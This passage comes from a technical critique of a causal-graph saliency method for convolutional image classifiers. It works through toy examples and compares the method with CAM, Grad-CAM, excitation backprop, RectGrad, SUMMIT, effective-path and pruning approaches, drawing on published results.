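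In the preprint, Ahmad and colleagues write that the eight critical conv2 channels for the digit 3 respond to different parts of the digit, and they show this on one correctly classified image. The claim is plausible, but channels with different filters would usually respond to different parts of a digit whether or not they were critical.

### Activations from the full network

Equation 3 uses the parents' activations, which Ahmad and colleagues define only as the activated signals in the layer. Read literally, this definition means the activations come from an ordinary run of the whole network, so nodes that the search excluded further back still contribute to them.

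Suppose half of the first parent's activation of 2 in the neuron example comes from a node that the search classed as harmful. Without that node, the parent's activation would be 1, its response 0.5 and the child's score 0.85. Equation 3 still gives a score of 1.1, because it excludes harmful nodes only from the layer directly before the child.

This weakens one of the main arguments for the method. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the noise in ordinary saliency maps to noisy features inside the network, and they write that their method can remove features that make the prediction worse. Equation 3 removes one layer of such features, while anything they contributed earlier is already part of the activations. An alternative would be to set every node outside the graph to zero, run the image again and use the activations from that run. The scores would then depend only on critical nodes, but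 they would describe an altered network that may behave differently from the original. Neither the paper nor the supplement mentions such a run. (Signals can also cancel along longer routes through the network, which a score based on one layer of parents cannot show.)

### The strongest filter on its own

An average doesn't show how much each parent contributed, so Ahmad and colleagues also show some responses individually. They use the last two convolutional layers of ResNet18 and photographs from two ImageNet classes. For several critical channels in the final layer, they display the response of the filter with the largest causal effect and mark the peak with a red dot. Each picture shows a single term of the sum in equation 3. In the neuron example, this would correspond to reporting only the fourth parent's 1.2, if that parent had the largest effect.

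It isn't clear how they ranked the filters. A filter belongs to one parent and one child, but below the last hidden layer Algorithm 1 measures only one effect per parent. If they ranked filters by that effect, the same parent would come first for every child, and the pictures would all show one parent's activation passed through different filters. If they measured each filter separately, they ran extra interventions that they don't describe.

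The red dot is also ambiguous. Ahmad and colleagues place it at the "absolute maximum response", which could mean the highest value in the map or the value furthest from zero. For parent Q in the channel example, the highest value is the 2 at the bottom right, but the −4 at the top right is furthest from zero. They seem to treat strong negative responses as informative, since they say that local maxima and minima help to pick out parts of objects. A viewer who sees only the dot can't tell whether the filter raised or lowered the child's pre-activation there.

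According to the preprint's caption, similar images give consistent results. The published caption omits this remark, and the four examples shown were only slight evidence for it.

### Combining the channels into one map

To compare their method with other saliency methods, Ahmad and colleagues need one map per image. They take the last convolutional layer, as is common, and aggregate the maps of its critical channels, but they give no formula for this step. In the supplement, they say equation 3 generates the explanations in their tests. That equation gives a separate map for each channel, so they must then use another rule to combine the maps.

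In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) split the making of a saliency map into two phases and show that well-known methods differ in both. A method first extracts a set of numbers at every location, then aggregates each set into one number. To aggregate, some methods add the numbers up, which Rebuffi and colleagues compare to a vote, some take the largest absolute value, and some take a norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). A method can also discard the negative numbers first.

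Two score maps show how much this matters: the one from the channel example, 1.5 0.5 / 0.5 2, and one from a second critical channel, −2.5 1 / 0.5 −1.5.

| Rule | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Largest absolute value | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Norm | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Norm without negative scores | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

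For the same two channels, the sum peaks at the top right, the largest absolute value and the norm both peak at the top left, and the norm without negative scores peaks at the bottom right. The choice of measure can therefore change which part of the image appears to have mattered.

The effect is also large on real images. Rebuffi and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC to test two versions of the gradient method that differ only in aggregation. They counted how often the highest point of the map fell on the right object or within 15 pixels of it. With VGG16, an older image classifier, taking the largest absolute value scored 86.6% and taking the sum scored 76.8%. With ResNet50, the figures were 83.9% and 80.0%. Each figure is for the layer where that version did best. The test measures how well a map locates the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

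In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues examine mistakes, such as a goose that ResNet18 labelled a house finch, using maps from the last convolutional layer and the graph of the true class. They report that the responses fall on different parts of the object in easy images but gather on a distracting object from the wrong class in hard images. They present this as showing why the network made these mistakes.

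The maps support a weaker conclusion, that channels which normally help the class "goose" received strong responses from the distracting region of this image. They don't show whether those responses raised the goose logit or the house finch logit, because equation 3 measures what a channel receives, not its effect on any output. Removing the channels for this image and comparing the two logits would answer that question directly.

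### From a small grid to the image

The last convolutional layer of ResNet18 produces 7 × 7 maps for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell must cover a 32 × 32 pixel block in the final picture. Ahmad and colleagues write that they upsample and normalise their maps "to reflect pixel-wise probabilities", but they do not say how they do either. The results are not probabilities in the usual sense, because a score can be negative and the calculation does not measure the chance of an event.

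Normalisation usually means stretching the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes a channel with very weak responses look as vivid as a channel with strong ones. It also distorts maps that contain negative scores. For example, Q's response of 1 −4 / 1 2 becomes 0.83 0 / 0.83 1, so a response half as large as the peak looks 83% as strong. Normalising the maps before aggregation rather than after also gives the weak channels more influence over the combined map.

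Upsampling can copy each cell's value across its block or blend smoothly between neighbouring cells. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) compares such options on a ResNet50 map and reports that the choice significantly affects how the map looks and how easy it is to interpret. Blending gives a more natural picture, but the smooth contours come from the interpolation, because the network's own map has only 49 values.

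Upsampling can also put a cell in the wrong position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives formulas for a cell's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. If Ahmad and colleagues' LeNet has the common layout without padding (a 5 × 5 convolution, a pooling step that halves the map and another 5 × 5 convolution), the receptive fields of conv2 cells are 14 pixels wide, and their centres run from pixel 6.5 to pixel 20.5 in an image 28 pixels wide. But stretching the 8 × 8 map over the whole image puts the first cell's centre at about pixel 1 and the last cell's at about pixel 26. Cells at the edges therefore appear about five pixels too far out, a large error for a digit about 20 pixels tall.

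ResNet18 pads its maps so that the receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on. Ordinary upsampling centres the cells near pixels 16, 48 and 80, which shifts the map half a cell to the right and half a cell down. The shift is easy to correct if the user knows about it.

The size of the receptive field is a harder problem. By the same formulas, a cell in ResNet18's last convolutional layer has a receptive field 435 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the image, so almost every pixel can affect every cell. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make this objection to class activation mapping, a family of methods that combines the channels of a convolutional layer into one map. These methods assume that a cell corresponds to the pixels underneath it, but nothing in the network guarantees this.

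The assumption has some basis, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually matter most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a central pixel can influence the cell through many paths across the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. They prove for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly, so in deep networks most of the influence comes from a fraction of the field.

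That fraction can still be much larger than a cell. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, measured the curve for the last maps of VGG16, where a cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and found a standard deviation of about 32 pixels across and 33 pixels down. Based on those figures, only about 4% of a cell's sensitivity lies within its own block.

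Kim and colleagues propose spreading each cell's value over the image with this bell curve. They tested this by using each map as a mask on its image and measuring how much of the network's confidence in the class disappeared. The average loss was 22% with their maps and 47% with Grad-CAM's. But their maps tend to be wider, so they hide less of the image. When they kept half of the pixels for both methods, the losses were 40% and 48%. They had also changed the formula for the map, so only part of the remaining difference may be due to the upsampling. A bell curve averaged over many images also cannot identify which pixels drove a cell's value in a particular image.

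Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network in which the mismatch is known exactly. They took a version of VGG16 with 14 × 14 final maps, fixed all the weights leading out of the bottom nine rows of those maps at zero, and trained the rest of the network. When a map is upsampled to the size of the image, these nine rows cover the bottom 144 of the image's 224 pixel rows. But only the bottom 54 pixel rows cannot affect the output, because the receptive fields of cells higher in the maps extend into the other 90.

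Grad-CAM and several related methods still highlighted parts of the region that could not affect the output. They give each channel one coefficient for its whole map, so they can't account for later layers using some positions and discarding others. Equation 3 has the same weakness because it has no term for the layers after the child. If a critical parent responds strongly at a position where every later weight is zero, the score map will still highlight that position.

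## The difference from saliency maps over all activations

Ahmad and colleagues contrast their score with methods that capture "a single saliency map from all activations". Input gradients, class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM and excitation backprop are standard methods that fit that description. None of them selects a fixed subset of nodes for a class in advance, but each weights a node by some measure of its effect on the class.

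### Input gradients

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. This is easy for a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image I₀:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

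S is the logit of the class, and one backward pass through the network computes w. At each ReLU, the gradient passes through only if the node was active. The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's gradient, or the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. In the toy network, the gradients of 3.5 and −1 become 3.5 and 1, so the map no longer shows that brightening the second pixel lowers the cat logit.

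A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and can miss the effect of larger ones. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls this the saturation problem. A node that its ReLU holds at zero passes back no gradient, even if a bigger change in the input would switch it on. This happens at node C in the toy network, where the gradient, like Ahmad and colleagues' search, gives the first pixel no credit for keeping C at zero.

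### CAM as an average over every parent

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer leads to global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its mean, and the means feed directly into the class outputs. If fₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at one location and wₖ is the weight from that channel to the class, the map is

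M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

The values of M add up to the class logit, apart from the bias and a constant factor, so the map divides the logit exactly among the locations. Each class has its own weights, so it also has its own map. In Zhou and colleagues' maps for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

CAM is equation 3 with the class output as the child and every channel as a parent. Channel k's response at a location is wₖ fₖ(x, y), and averaging these responses over all K channels gives M/K. Keeping only the J critical channels gives

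s(x, y) = (1/J) × Σ wₖ fₖ(x, y), summed over the critical channels,

which is a CAM with some channels missing.

Ahmad and colleagues draw their maps one step lower, with the channels of the last convolutional layer as the children, so they leave out the weight from a channel to the class. They don't state how they combine channels. Unless they include the weight at that point, a critical channel with a weight of 0.01 can count as much as one with a weight of 1.

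### Grad-CAM

Many networks have further layers between the last convolution and the output, so there is no single weight from a channel to the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the gradient of the class logit y instead:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(x, y), summed over the Z locations,

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

Aₖ is channel k's activation map, and αₖ is proportional to how fast the logit rises when every activation in the channel increases by the same amount. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every location and proportional to wₖ. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, up to scale, with the negative values set to zero.

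The ReLU comes after the sum, so a negative response can still cancel a positive one at the same location. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that locations with a negative total probably belong to other classes. They report that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used their network to show that one coefficient for a whole channel can highlight regions the network ignores. A single coefficient can also hide a channel that matters. If a channel's gradient is +2 in the left half of its map and −2 in the right half, its αₖ is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map even though its activation at every position affects the logit.

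### Excitation backprop

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, start with a probability of 1 at the class output and spread it down through the network. Each node divides its share among the nodes that feed it, in proportion to their responses, and skips every connection with a negative weight. If pᵢ is the share of child i and rⱼᵢ is the response it receives from parent j, the parent's share is

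pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ × rⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₖ rₖᵢ⁺,

where r⁺ equals r for a positive weight and zero for a negative one. The rule assumes that activations are never negative. Adding up the shares of all channels at each location gives the map. Zhang and colleagues call a node's share its marginal winning probability, which is why Ahmad and colleagues label the method MWP in their figures.

The formula above uses "parent" for the node closer to the input, as Ahmad and colleagues do. But Zhang and colleagues trace the probability down from the output, so their parent node is in the upper layer and its children are below it. *Excitation Dropout* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) uses the same convention as Zhang and colleagues.

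On the first cat image, the cat output of the toy network receives 3 from A and 2 from B, so A gets a share of 0.6 and B gets 0.4. Only the first pixel has a positive weight into A, so it takes all of A's share. B receives 1 from the first pixel and 2 from the second, which divides its share into 0.13 and 0.27. The first pixel ends up with 0.73 and the second with 0.27. But brightening the second pixel lowers the cat logit. The second pixel gets over a quarter of the credit because the rule skips its negative weight into A. (Zhang and colleagues stop above the pixels, because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. The toy pixels are positive, so the rule works there too.)

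Zhang and colleagues noticed a related problem in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, where the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Their contrastive version adds an imaginary "non-elephant" output whose weights are the elephant weights with the signs flipped. It subtracts the map for this output from the elephant map and sets negative values to zero.

Excitation backprop also scores every hidden node it passes through, which weakens Ahmad and colleagues' complaint that saliency methods can't explain the inside of a network. Zunino and colleagues used these scores during training to switch off high-scoring neurons more often, so that the network had to learn alternatives. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, this raised test accuracy to 35.8%, compared with 28.9% for the best of three rival schemes. A simpler version that used only the size of each activation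 did only slightly worse, so the gain doesn't show that the scores are specific to a class.

### Three channels under four rules

A small example shows where these rules agree and disagree. Suppose three channels feed a class with weights 1, 0.5 and −1. On one image, channel 1 has the value 4 at location P, channel 2 has the value 2 at location Q, channel 3 has the value 3 at one location, and all other values are zero. The responses are 4, 1 and −3, which add up to 2 no matter where channel 3 fires. If the channels fire reliably on images of the class, the search will list channels 1 and 2 as critical and channel 3 as harmful.

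| Rule | P and Q if channel 3 fires at a third location | P and Q if channel 3 fires at P |
|---|---|---|
| CAM with negative values clipped | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Average over the two critical parents | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 |

If channel 3 fires at a third location, CAM has a value of −3 there, which clipping sets to zero. All four rules then agree up to scale. If channel 3 fires at P, CAM gives P and Q the same value, 1, while the two-parent score is still four times as high at P as at Q.

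The two-parent map is more useful if channel 3 is noise that happens to fall on P, because leaving it out reveals evidence for the class. But if channel 3 detects something that distinguishes a rival class, as it might, the two-parent map hides counter-evidence. The numbers are the same in both cases. CAM, however, correctly measures how much each location adds to the logit, by construction. Setting all three channels to zero at either P or Q lowers the sum of the responses by 1.

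Excitation backprop gives the same 4 to 1 ratio as the two-parent score without any interventions, because it uses only the signs of the weights. The per-node significance test also sorts reliably active nodes in the last hidden layer by the signs of their weights, as its algebra showed. In this layer, the causal search would therefore add little to excitation backprop except to drop nodes that rarely fire. Its interventions can contribute more in deeper layers, where a weight's sign alone does not determine a node's effect on the class.

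### Do noisy features explain noisy maps?

Ahmad and colleagues cite *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) for their claim that noisy features cause noisy maps. This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who upsampled maps with a bell curve. Kim, Seo and colleagues hypothesize that networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. If part of the background gives a node a positive pre-activation, the ReLU passes it on, and the background gets a non-zero gradient. Since a gradient is a product over many layers, a small irrelevant value near the output can grow large by the time it reaches the pixels.

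Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They covered the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-pixel-wide patch of random values and trained a network on these images. The patch carried no information about the class, but the gradient maps were not zero there. They conclude that gradient maps can be misleading.

That conclusion is too strong. A gradient measures whether the output would change if a pixel changed, and a network's output can depend on pixels that are useless for the task. In one version of the experiment, every image had the same patch, so training did nothing to make the output independent of those pixels. The map may have correctly shown that the output depended on the patch, even though the patch was useless for the task. Kim and colleagues also caution that the experiment doesn't show that all noise comes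 from irrelevant features.

In a second experiment, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and gradually blanked out activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background. The gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score shrank more when they blanked out the object. But in the activation maps, background features seemed to pass through the layers about as readily as object features. They judged this by eye and left a proper count to future work, so the central claim, that networks don't filter by relevance, has the weakest support.

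If the hypothesis is right, removing harmful nodes addresses only part of the problem it describes, because Kim and colleagues' irrelevant features have little effect on the decision, while a harmful node has a significant one. Equation 3 also drops parents with no significant effect, but it keeps or drops whole channels, and Kim and colleagues' noise appears at particular locations. A critical channel that responds to a dog's fur may also respond to a carpet, and selecting that channel keeps both responses.

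Their own remedy, RectGrad, works on single units, meaning one channel at one location. During the backward pass, it lets the gradient through unit i only if

aᵢ × Rᵢ > τ,

where aᵢ is the unit's activation, Rᵢ is the gradient that arrives from the layer above, and τ is a percentile of these products within the layer. The method recalculates τ for every image. In their main visual comparison, only the top 2% of units in each layer passed.

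Ahmad and colleagues' maps may also look clean simply because they come from the last convolutional layer, so no gradient travels back to the pixels and the noise that Kim and colleagues describe can't build up. CAM and Grad-CAM have the same advantage, but Ahmad and colleagues don't compare their method with either. Their experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing parents from the benefit of stopping at the last layer.

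RectGrad produces clean maps, but its rule keeps only large positive products and discards negative ones, however large. Kim and colleagues defend this with an example of four responses (3, 20, −100 and 0). The −100 dominates the total of −77, but their rule selects the 20. They reason that a classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so the important units are those that raise it.

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested what this does to the map. For each image, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the least likely class, then measured the correlation between the two. It averaged 0.99 for RectGrad and 0.44 for plain gradients. When they changed RectGrad's rule to keep large negative products too, its correlation fell to 0.72. Kim and colleagues had tried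 a similar variant and rejected it because its maps often highlighted the background.

Kim and colleagues had reported that RectGrad was at least as sensitive to the class as competing methods. They flipped the prediction by making tiny changes to images, then checked whether the maps changed. Khakzar and colleagues' test is more direct, because it changes the class while keeping the image the same.

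### Parents from many images, activations from one

Simonyan and colleagues describe a synthetic image that maximises a class's score, which shows how the network represents the class in general, and a saliency map, which is computed for one photograph. Ahmad and colleagues' score map falls between the two, because the search selects the parent nodes using many images of a class, while the activations in equation 3 come from a single test image.

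CAM is a similar mixture, since training fixes the class weights and only the activations depend on the image. Input gradients and excitation backprop recalculate each node's influence for every image. Grad-CAM does too when the network has more nonlinear layers after the chosen one.

A fixed list of parents can leave out a channel that was decisive for a particular image. Suppose a channel has a large positive weight to the class but fires on only one of the 100 images in the search. The absolute value of its t is then 1.0, well below the threshold of 1.98, so the search drops it. If the channel then fires strongly on a test image and determines the classification, it contributes to the CAM map but is missing from a map built from the critical parents.

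The fixed list makes images of the same class easier to compare, because every map uses the same nodes. It also removes one source of instability, since adding noise to an image can't change which parents count. This stability comes from the design, so it would be there even if the search had picked the wrong parents.

### The white wolf and the choice of class

The distinction between class and image matters most when the network misclassifies an image, because there are then two classes to choose from. When ResNet18 labelled a white wolf a Malamute, Ahmad and colleagues' method used the top two nodes of a causal graph to mark the head and body. They compared their method with five older ones: integrated gradients, the input gradient, the input gradient multiplied by the input, DeconvNet (a variant of the gradient) and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn.

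According to the caption, which mentions the "wrong class", the two nodes explain the prediction. This wording suggests that Ahmad and colleagues used the graph for Malamute, but the caption doesn't identify the graph. They used the graph of the true class for the goose and for another white wolf, which ResNet18 misclassified as a lion.

The three channels from the earlier example show why this matters. If the weights 1, 0.5 and −1 belong to "white wolf" and channel 3 fires at P, the responses for white wolf add up to 2. If "Malamute" has the weights 0.5, 0 and 1, its responses add up to 5, so the network predicts Malamute.

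- With the white wolf graph, the parents are channels 1 and 2, and the map has 2 at P and 0.5 at Q.
- With the Malamute graph, the parents are channels 1 and 3, and the map has 2.5 at P and 0 at Q.
- Subtracting the white wolf CAM from the Malamute CAM, without clipping, gives 4 at P and −1 at Q.

Both graphs give a map that peaks at P, so a viewer would see the same highlighted head and couldn't tell from either map why Malamute beat white wolf. The difference between the two CAMs explains the result because its values add up to 3, which is Malamute's lead. At P, channel 3 contributes +6 to that lead and channel 1 contributes −2, so channel 3 caused the mistake.

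The white wolf graph leaves out this channel because it is harmful to white wolf. Algorithm 1 does record harmful nodes, and Ahmad and colleagues use that list when they try to repair a network's accuracy. Their maps of mistakes would be much more informative if they showed the responses of the harmful nodes next to those of the critical ones.

### Maps from earlier layers

Equation 3 can produce a map at any convolutional layer, and Ahmad and colleagues show maps for both conv1 and conv2 of LeNet. Methods that use all the activations often work worse in earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM distinguished classes much less well at shallower layers.

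Rebuffi and colleagues measured the decline with the pointing game, which tests whether a map's highest point falls on the right object. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM hit the object 90.3% of the time at its best layer, but at most layers before the last convolution it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 69.6%.

They blame the averaging of the gradient. With one coefficient per channel, the map can separate a dog from a cat in the same picture only if some channels respond more to one animal than the other, but channels in early layers respond to simpler features that both animals share.

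Khakzar and colleagues examined a change that seems to fix this. They took the absolute value of each channel's contribution before summing them, a form of what they call positive aggregation. In the three-channel example with channel 3 at P, this adds 3 to P's score instead of subtracting 3, so P scores 7 and Q scores 1. With this change, Grad-CAM produced clear outlines of objects even in early layers.

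But the outlines were nearly the same for every class. In VGG16's four earlier blocks of layers, the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. In the last layer, positive aggregation raised this correlation from 0.03 to 0.69. The maps also barely changed when Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones.

They confirmed the problem with a variant of the pointing game on photographs that contain several kinds of object. They used the top class's map for every object, instead of making a map for each object's class. This should lower accuracy, because a map for "dog" shouldn't highlight the cat. With ordinary Grad-CAM, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 48.9%, but with positive aggregation it fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%.

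Excitation backprop shares this weakness. Rebuffi and colleagues found correlations close to 1 at every layer they tested, and Khakzar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 for an equivalent rule. The contrastive version, which restores the negative weights at the class output, had the correlation closest to zero in Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison.

These results raise a concern about Ahmad and colleagues' method, although they don't transfer directly. When the class is the child, the method drops every channel with a negative weight, which is also a form of positive aggregation. The most similar method that Khakzar and colleagues tested is Grad-CAM++, which sets negative gradients to zero instead of flipping their sign. Its correlation was 0.37 in the last layer and 0.65 in the first block. When the children are channels, equation 3 keeps the sign of each response, so the similarity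 is weaker.

The conv1 channels shared by LeNet's graphs for 3 and 8 are a more direct example, because combining their score maps without class weights gives the same map for both digits. Ahmad and colleagues don't report testing how much their maps depend on the class.

One possible repair is to stop averaging the gradient. Rebuffi and colleagues tested a method called linear approximation, which multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own location and adds up the products with their signs:

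Σₖ gₖ(x, y) × Aₖ(x, y), where gₖ(x, y) = ∂y/∂Aₖ(x, y).

With ResNet50, it scored 90.2% in the pointing game at its best layer and 91.2% when they combined several layers, the highest result in their comparison. Equation 3 could use the same factor. Multiplying each child's score by the gradient of the class logit at that child and location would make the map depend on the class without changing the choice of parents. The product would also be zero wherever all the later weights are zero, as in the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built.

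But keeping the sign may not be enough. Khakzar and colleagues found that, for many images, maps from plain gradients still looked alike across classes. They acknowledge that this conflicts with earlier findings, including those of Rebuffi and colleagues.

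## Other rules for choosing and weighting parent nodes

Ahmad and colleagues choose parents by their effect on the class, then score a child by the responses it receives from those parents. Other researchers choose parents differently, and even the simplest rules select different parents in the example with four parents. Choosing by largest weight selects the third parent, which has a weight of 2 but an activation of 0, so its response is 0. Choosing by largest activation or largest response selects the fourth parent, which has an activation of 3 and a response of 1.2.

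Weights are the easiest to use because they require no images. In 2020, Chris Olah and others used them to trace a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier, back to channels for wheels, windows and car bodies. But *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of picking neurons and found that removing either those with the largest weights or random ones barely affected accuracy. Most other rules start from the response or something close to it. They differ in how many parents they keep and how they get from one image to a whole class.

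### A share of the child's value

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, keep the fewest parents whose responses add up to a chosen share θ of the child's value:

minimise |K| subject to Σ aₖwₖ ≥ θ × z, summed over the parents k in K.

Here K is the set of parents to keep and z is the child's pre-activation. K is found by sorting the responses from largest to smallest and adding them up until the total reaches the threshold.

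In the four-parent example, the pre-activation is 1.3. With θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.65, and the fourth parent alone exceeds it with 1.2. With θ = 0.95, the threshold is 1.235, so the rule adds the first parent, which brings the total to 2.2.

That total is 169% of the child's value, so θ is not really a share. The rule never counts the second parent's response of −1.0, even with θ = 1. If z left out the bias of 0.1, the threshold for θ = 0.95 would fall to 1.14, and the fourth parent would be enough to reach it.

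The search starts at the output for the predicted class, finds its parents, then their parents, and so on down to the first layer. Qiu and colleagues call the result the effective path, by analogy with the path a program takes through its code. The search selects parents separately for each child, whereas Algorithm 1 keeps one list for all the targets in a layer.

In a convolutional layer, they treat every position in a channel as a separate neuron. A path can therefore include a channel at some positions and leave it out at others, which isn't possible when selecting whole channels.

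The path for a class is the union of the paths for all its correctly classified training images. The path for the whole network is the union over all the training images. With θ = 0.5, the network's path contains 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. The path for any single image is much smaller. Including another image can add connections to a union but never remove them, so these percentages also depend on the number of images.

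In LeNet, the paths for two digits have an average overlap of about 0.5 (the connections they share, divided by the connections in either path). The overlap is about 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike. The same ratio is 0.30 for Ahmad and colleagues' graphs for 3 and 8, but they count nodes instead of connections and don't take a union over images, so the two results are hard to compare.

Qiu and colleagues used the paths to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. Such an image tends to use connections that are missing from the path of the class the network assigns it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their detector scored up to 0.95 with LeNet and mostly 0.88 to 0.89 with ResNet-50, so the paths do contain information about the decision. But in AlexNet, detection of nearly every attack stopped improving once the path covered the last three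 layers, which are all fully connected. These results therefore give little support to the part of the path in the convolutional layers.

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids the weakness of a plain union, in which one odd image can add a neuron. For each image, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the class logit among the neurons of each layer in turn. The image's path consists of the neurons with the largest shares in each layer, taken until their total exceeds a fraction α of the logit. *NPC* then groups the images of a class into a few clusters with similar paths. It keeps a neuron in a cluster's path only if the neuron appears in more than a set proportion of the individual paths, with candidate thresholds from 60% to 90%. An unusual kind of image can still have its own cluster, which a single list for the whole class doesn't allow.

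### Summit and PageRank

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive tool that shows which channels of InceptionV1 respond to each ImageNet class and how those channels connect. To score a connection, Hohman and colleagues convolve the parent's activation map with the filter that connects it to the child. They call the highest value in the resulting map the parent's influence. In equation 3, Ahmad and colleagues average the same map instead of taking its maximum.

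In the earlier example, the response maps were 2 5 / 0 2 for channel P and 1 −4 / 1 2 for channel Q. Taking the maximum of each map gives P an influence of 5 and Q an influence of 2, although Q's strongest effect on the child is the −4. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know how strongly a feature such as a dog's ear appears, while a sum might reflect how many places it appears in. Summing the maps would give P a score of 9 and Q a score of 0.

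They build the graph for a class in four steps:

1. For each image and each child, they give one point to each of the five parents with the most influence. A connection's weight is its total over all the images of the class.
2. For each image, they list the most active channels in each layer, starting from the top and stopping when the list holds 3% of the layer's total activation (using each channel's highest value). A channel's weight is the number of images that list it.
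3. They run personalised PageRank on the network of channels and connections.
4. In each layer, they keep the channels with the highest PageRank scores until these make up 7.5% of the layer's total.

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, works like a walker who moves from channel to channel, taking heavier connections more often. In the personalised version, the walker sometimes jumps to a channel picked in proportion to its weight from step 2. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so it scores well if it is often among the most active and has strong connections to other high-scoring channels. This step takes about 30 seconds per class.

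Counting points ignores how large each influence is. A parent with an influence of 5 and one with 0.6 both get one point if they are in the top five, and a child with only one important parent still gives one point to each of five parents.

The larger problem is that none of these steps uses the class logit. A class's graph can therefore include channels that respond strongly to every photograph and channels that lower the logit. In the graph for tench, a freshwater fish, Hohman and colleagues found a channel that seems to detect hands holding a fish, and they write that the prediction depends on it. This is plausible if many of the photographs show an angler with a catch, but the counts only show that the channel is active and well connected on tench images. To show dependence, they would have to remove the channel and check whether the tench logit falls.

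### The objection to pruning

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of neurons that gives nearly the same output when everything else is off. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

minimise (p(x) − p(x; N))² + λ|N|,

where p(x) is the network's prediction for image x, p(x; N) is the prediction using only the neurons in N, and λ sets the penalty for a larger set. This is a pruning objective, the kind of criterion that engineers use to shrink a network.

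Several sets of channels can satisfy the objective about equally well. Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found two sets that preserved its prediction for a photograph of a deer about equally well. Each set included a different channel that detected the deer's head. The network may well use both channels, but the objective doesn't reward keeping the second once the first is included. To choose between such sets, Cao and colleagues favour channels that also appear in the sets for the other images under comparison.

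In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection. Removing one neuron can switch on another that was silent, and the search may then keep the newly active neuron. (All three researchers who tested positive aggregation also co-wrote this paper.) In the toy network, C is silent on the first cat image, with a pre-activation of −1. Removing the first pixel raises this to 1, so C starts to fire. If the search kept C because it helped restore the original output, C would appear in the explanation of a decision in which it never fired.

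To prove that this can happen, they wrote a pruning algorithm that repeatedly removes the least important active neuron, never a silent one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network.

That figure exaggerates the practical problem, since they designed the algorithm to fail. They also tested distillation guided routing, a published method that learns how far to open a gate on each neuron. When all the gates started at 1, as its inventors set them, about 8% of the selected neurons had been silent. With random starting values, the selected neurons differed much more from the originally active ones. So the objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how the search runs.

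Their alternative ranks neurons by contribution. The simpler version is

cᵢ = |aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ|,

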